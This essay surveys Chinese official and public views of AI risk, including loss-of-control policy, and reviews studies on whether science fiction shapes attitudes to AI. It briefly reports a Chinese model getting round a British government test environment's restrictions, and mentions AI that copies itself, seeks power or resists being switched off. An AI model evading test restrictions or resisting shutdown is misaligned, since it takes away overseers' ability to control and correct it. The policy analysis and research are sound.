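A DeepSeek representative said that he viewed AI's possible impact on society negatively and that technology companies should act as a "defender", according to Gizmodo's *'I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.'* He was talking mainly about lost jobs, which also worry Ma Qianzu.

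People in China who follow AI read Western documents about risk. During Wang's trip, people online were discussing Anthropic's 245-page report on the abilities and dangers of its Claude Mythos Preview model. They were mostly trying to work out how advanced the model was, because they could not use it.

Chinese companies now face the problem in their own products. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026. If Wang is right that the companies leave such questions to the state, officials' views matter a great deal.

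### From political content to loss of control

For years, officials worried mainly about what AI might produce on political topics. Singer and colleagues note that the 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to assess their products chiefly for politically sensitive content. A committee chaired by Xue Lan had already stated in its 2021 ethical norms that AI must always remain under human control, but only as a general principle.

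The AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts wrote under the guidance of the internet regulator, went further in September 2024. According to The Straits Times, it said nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. A second version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

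*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to another growing concern in the second version, the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The subject is uncomfortable for China because its companies are known for releasing such models. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third version, published in September 2026, extends oversight to open-source models and AI agents.

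Xi Jinping has also become more explicit about AI risk. In April 2025 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He wanted China to achieve superiority in the technology, but called for new laws and a system for monitoring risks, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). On 8 July 2026 he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) argues that his concern has shifted from what might go wrong to what is already going wrong.

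Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text of his speech (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always be under human control. The Chinese text is stronger. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati noted that it uses the word *shikong*, "loss of control". Xi had used the word in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI.

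Arcesati doubts that he means quite what Western safety researchers mean by "control". In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for home-grown technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech used it to include preserving people's own judgement and power. That concern is closer to the one in Wang Jinkang's prize-winning novel about Big Mama, whose people are safe but have nothing left to decide, than to the fear of a machine that tries to kill people.

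Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change of tone to the progress of Chinese AI. In Lu's account, Chinese leaders saw the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant and somebody else's problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, the leaders have to think about those dangers, and sounding responsible also helps them win customers and allies abroad. If Lu is right, official concern has little to do with stories, old or new.

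### What the rules cover

So far the government has been quicker to regulate present harms. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the government's method "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new use of AI instead of one large law.

AI companions, chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives, are a good example. They were among the subjects of three sets of measures that Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, dates to July 2026. In draft companion rules published in December 2025, the internet regulator proposed that companies remind people to take a break after two hours and have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. The danger here is that people will like the machine too much, so a public that grew up with friendly robots would need this protection more than one that grew up with the Terminator.

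The guidelines for AI agents deal with control more directly. Three government bodies issued them in May 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first attempt to treat agents as a subject of their own. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This could be as minor as an agent booking the wrong flight when the user cannot interrupt it, but the ability to interrupt an agent would also matter in more serious cases.

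China requires tests for consumer AI products. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes these tests as stronger than any American requirement. National standards also mention loss of control. But *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that when the authorities began to build a common safety test for large models in July 2026, the concerns included data leaks and made-up answers. The enforcement cases Mills describes involved apps that failed to label AI-generated material.

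The government now plans to go further. In November 2026 the state economic planning agency announced plans for safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, and for laws on data, computing power and algorithms. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, says the plan also covers monitoring job losses and protecting displaced workers. It gives no timetable.

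Even so, officials are still pursuing the AI Plus targets. When the minister of state security warned about advanced AI in September 2026, he was referring to the danger that American models posed to Chinese infrastructure. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic. Officials thus hold much the same position as the Tsinghua and Peking students, who favour regulation but oppose a pause.

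### Where fiction comes in

Zeng is the clearest case of a Chinese expert on AI risk who uses fiction to explain his views. He traces his career to Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, which supports the idea that films can influence a scientist. But that film is American, and the lesson he drew from MOSS, the AI in a Chinese film, was a warning.

The *Three-Body* books gave Chinese business a popular expression, "dimensional strike". In the trilogy, an alien civilisation destroys the solar system by collapsing it from three dimensions into two. Chinese entrepreneurs use the term when a company with better technology enters a market and overwhelms the firms already there. Their use of it to describe business competition suggests that readers can enjoy a frightening book without becoming more frightened of technology.

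Chinese researchers' public warnings about AI usually draw on sources other than science fiction, though *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says they "have read the sci-fi", and no doubt many have. The statement Zeng signed compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Huang ended his 2015 article with a line from Alan Turing, which he translated into classical Chinese. Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and a fine horse. Wang did think of a film, the 1999 Hollywood Asimov adaptation *Bicentennial Man*, when a Unitree robot danced towards her, but the engineers had not mentioned it.

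The dangerous AI in the 2024 framework becomes self-aware before it seeks power, as machines in films tend to do, which may show the influence of fiction. Safety researchers generally think self-awareness is unnecessary, since a system can resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its task. But the drafters' idea could also have come from research. In a 2021 technical paper on the risks of AGI, Huang and six colleagues listed "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one of three sources of danger.

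## Whether stories change attitudes to AI

Yi Zeng can name the film that led him to his career, but most people could not say where their opinion of AI came from. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve may have forgotten the plot and still feel uneasy around robots. Researchers therefore have to study large numbers of people to detect the influence of stories, and most of the people they have studied are American.

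### Cultivation theory

The usual theory, cultivation theory, comes from research on television. From the late 1960s, the American communication scholar George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to believe that the world is like the one on their screens. Violent crime was far more common on American television than in real life, so heavy viewers should overestimate their chance of being attacked. They may also come to distrust strangers.

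Researchers distinguish between effects on estimates of fact and effects on attitudes. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AGI in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. Someone who has watched stories about machine revolts for decades might expect AGI soon, dread it, or both, while someone who grew up with Iron Egg, the household robot in Ye Yonglie's fiction, might expect it just as soon and look forward to it.

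Gerbner's idea concerns repeated exposure to a message, not a single work. This suits the cultural account, which is about what whole generations read and watched. It also makes the account very hard to test, because researchers cannot assign children to spend twenty years on stories about friendly robots.

A survey could not show that stories about helpful robots change attitudes just by finding that people who read many of them like AI more than other people do. The stories may have persuaded them, but a typical reader might be a young engineer who likes AI because it helps him at work, or who picked up the stories because he already liked robots. Following him for a few years would not completely solve the problem, because his attitude could also be affected by a better assistant on his phone or by evening news reports praising a new Chinese model.

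Surveys of film viewing are hard to interpret. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of the films were more positive about robots, and *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* contributed to this link. All three have likeable robots, so seeing them may have made people more positive, or people who already liked robots may have chosen to see them.

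Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading. Yet uploading goes badly in *Transcendence* and is illegal in *The Wandering Earth II*. Viewers may get used to a technology they often see on screen, however it is portrayed.

### The "killer robots" experiment

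Fung and Etienne's argument depends on popular culture shaping what people think about AI. Their evidence is a 2018 experiment by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter on attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Young and Carpenter described the work for Good Authority, a political science website.

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

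Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been thinking about the films, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population.

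This is nearly the opposite of what Fung and Etienne's argument requires. The passage they quote in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* limits the effect to "sci-fi literate members of the American public", but they use it to explain the attitudes of whole populations. The experiment better supports a narrower version of their argument. Science fiction fans are probably common among people who build AI or write guidelines for it, so films could influence those groups without much affecting a national poll.

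Even the result for fans is ambiguous. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned who got the film questions first, but not who had seen the films. Their experiment therefore shows that reminding fans of the films made them more hostile to autonomous weapons, but not whether the films had made them hostile in the first place. A person can also oppose autonomous weapons and still be comfortable with chatbots.

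### The same Americans six months later

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) dealt with part of the problem in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by surveying the same people twice. They questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them check whether science fiction viewers had changed their minds more than other people.

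The researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. Many more, 554, said "robots". People who mentioned science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than others, after controlling for factors such as education and politics.

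Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in support for AI over the six months, but following technology news did. People who followed it almost every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

Watching science fiction was linked to support for AI only in combination with other habits. Support rose with the amount of science fiction people watched if they followed technology news closely, but fell with it if they often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. These combinations were statistically significant, but added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in support that the researchers could explain.

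Brewer and colleagues think the news may shape how viewers interpret fiction about AI. American coverage that year presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, so people who followed the news closely may have mainly remembered the helpful robots in films. If the same thing happens in China, where media coverage is even more favourable, even stories about dangerous AI might do little to reduce enthusiasm. Fiction would then play a small part in the state-and-growth account, and the direction of its effect would depend on news coverage.

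The six-month result does not count against the argument that the first stories people hear matter most, because questioning people twice is a good way to detect new effects but misses an effect that was already complete in childhood.

### What people think straight after reading

Random assignment is the best way to deal with the problem that people choose what they read. If researchers assign the texts at random, the readers of each text should be alike on average in everything else.

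Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, did this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, in versions that did or did not describe AI in human terms. Another 97 read extracts from articles warning of catastrophe. Before and after reading, everyone answered separate sets of questions on loss of control, the replacement of workers and AI's overall effect on society. One statement on loss of control was that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems.

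Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference, but the warnings changed people's views substantially. Opinions about AI can therefore change within a session that took 38 minutes on average. However, the warnings were arguments rather than stories, and the message of an article about catastrophe is much easier to identify than that of *The Wandering Earth II*. The participants also answered immediately, while the warnings were fresh in their minds, and some participants had probably guessed what the researchers were looking for.

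Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined texts about AI with pictures. Support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly robot beside a text about progress, and lowest among those who saw a menacing one, such as Skynet, beside a text about AI getting out of control. This fits the idea that fictional images affect attitudes most when the news around them gives a similar view of AI.

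*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which people were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, after exposure to dystopian stories. This gives an authoritarian government more reason to worry about films that show rebels than about films that show robots. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, which weakens the suggestion that cyberpunk taught Europeans to distrust the people who control AI. However, a few hours of dystopian fiction may have less effect than decades of it.

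### Evidence from China

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether Chinese people who read or watch more science fiction think differently about AI, although people often claim that they do.

The closest evidence is a survey by Cui and Wu, who asked 738 Chinese internet users in November 2017 how often they followed AI on television, in newspapers and on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat. People who followed AI more often on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, while those who followed it more often in newspapers saw fewer. Use of these four sources was not associated with how much risk people saw. In their summary of the survey, Brauner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the government controls the media, which portray AI favourably.

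Media use accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in how beneficial people thought AI would be, after allowing for things like age and emotions about AI. The measure of risk was rather poor, because it averaged agreement with four quite different statements. One was that AI would threaten human society, but another was that it would change living standards, which an optimist could also believe.

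Still, the result resembles the pattern in larger surveys, where Chinese and American respondents differ more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Favourable news could help explain that pattern. Cui and Wu's survey is evidence for the state-and-growth account, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the cultural account because they did not ask about novels or films.

*Suspicious of AI?* describes a more direct test of whether Chinese people are less troubled by autonomous machines. In a series of studies, people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about AI when they saw it as more autonomous, partly because it then seemed a greater threat to society. The last study included both Chinese and American participants, and the researchers did not find a difference between the two groups in the effect of autonomy. If Chinese stories or philosophy made people comfortable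 with machines that act on their own, the effect should have been weaker among the Chinese participants. The Chinese participants were more positive about AI overall, but the researchers attributed this to weaker concerns about privacy.

In a newer experiment, run in April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock Weibo post warning of an AI risk (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The risk was either visible or invisible, and the post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. This made 12 groups of about 53 people.

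Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading the post. They also rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI. Zhang released the data in June without results, so anyone can check whether a warning from the government reduces trust more than the same warning from a scientist. If it does, that would support the state-and-growth account. The data can show less about fear because every group read about a risk, leaving no control group.

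People also learn from their own bad experiences with AI. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about chatbots' false answers, and linked these to how people judged media hype, the government's performance and the risks of AI. A student whose chatbot has invented three references for her essay has a reason to be cautious that doesn't come from any story.

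### Before and after *The Wandering Earth II*

Chinese opinion of AI products became more favourable between 2022 and 2025, a period that included the release of *The Wandering Earth II* in January 2023. If frightening films made people wary of AI, opinion should have become less favourable. In the 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Stanford HAI reports a nine-point rise, which would make the 2025 figure about 87%.

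The film clearly did not turn the country against AI. Chinese attitudes were not especially suspicious before MOSS first appeared in 2019, either. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* cites an Ipsos survey from September 2018 in which about 70% of Chinese respondents trusted AI. The 70% and the 78% are answers to different questions, so they do not form a trend.

But the rise does not show how the film affected attitudes to AI, because chatbots were spreading and improving in the same years. The film could, for example, have lowered support by three points while better products raised it by twelve.

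The film would also have needed a very strong effect to show up in a national poll. Even if nobody went twice, its ticket sales would cover only 6% or 7% of the population. If one viewer in ten had turned against AI as a result, the national figure would have fallen by less than one percentage point. People who answer online surveys are more likely than the population as a whole to have seen the film, but even if a fifth of them had, the fall would have been only two points. A poll of 1,000 people can easily be off by that much by chance.

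An unchanged figure of 78% would also have been ambiguous. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which uses a national survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, found that people generally inclined to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. A film about a very powerful computer might likewise make viewers both more impressed and more afraid, and a question about the balance between the two could miss both changes.

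The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that Chinese worry about AI fell slightly over much the same period, which makes a large and lasting scare unlikely. But they asked about AI in general, and someone could leave the cinema convinced that people might lose control of a superintelligence in 2060 without feeling any more worried about the AI in his phone.

### A study that would settle more

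A better study would randomly assign Chinese and American readers to different versions of one story. In the first, a city's AI helps people through a flood. In the second, the AI pursues an aim of its own and people can no longer stop it. In the third, it obeys a corrupt mayor perfectly. The fourth has the flood but no AI. The researchers could send out a chapter a day for a month, much as web fiction sites do, which would come closer to the long-term exposure Gerbner had in mind than a single sitting would.

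They should then ask separately about lost jobs, privacy, misuse, loss of control, existential risk and benefits, because a story can easily change attitudes to one of these without affecting the others. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, an AlphaGalileo announcement, describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that talk of existential risk does not distract people from AI's immediate harms.

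It would also help to separate what people can imagine from what they think is likely, as *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) does in its interviews with young adults. After two *Wandering Earth* films, many Chinese people can picture a computer that decides to destroy humanity, but they may think this is very unlikely to happen.

The researchers would ask the most important questions six weeks after the last chapter, in a survey that appears unrelated. If the effect has gone by then, stories of this kind probably can't explain attitudes that last for decades. To detect a fairly small difference between two versions (a fifth of a standard deviation), the researchers would need about 400 people per version at the end. Brewer and colleagues lost 38% of their respondents between surveys. With similar losses, a study of four versions in two countries would need about 5,000 people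 at the start, which is affordable given how long people have argued about the question.

If the cultural account is right, people who read the story about a helpful AI should fear losing control less than those who read the flood story, and people who read the one about a rebellious AI should fear it more. These differences should appear in both countries and still be present after six weeks. If the state-and-growth account is right, the effects should be small and fade. Sceptics would expect Chinese and American readers to respond in much the same way, whatever the size of the effect.

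Even if the stories had no lasting effect on adults, they might have one on children. Researchers could test this on ten-year-olds with their parents' consent, but they would have to follow the children for thirty years to learn what they thought at forty.

Researchers could run a cheaper study around the first part of *The Wandering Earth III*, which is due to open in February 2027. They could question a few thousand people in January, give free tickets to half of them at random, and question everyone again in March. They would compare everyone who was offered a ticket with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they saw the film, because people who choose to see it may already differ from those who don't. Many people without a free ticket would go anyway, so the sample would have to be large. The researchers would also need to ask viewers what they thought MOSS had done and why, since viewers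 disagree about both.
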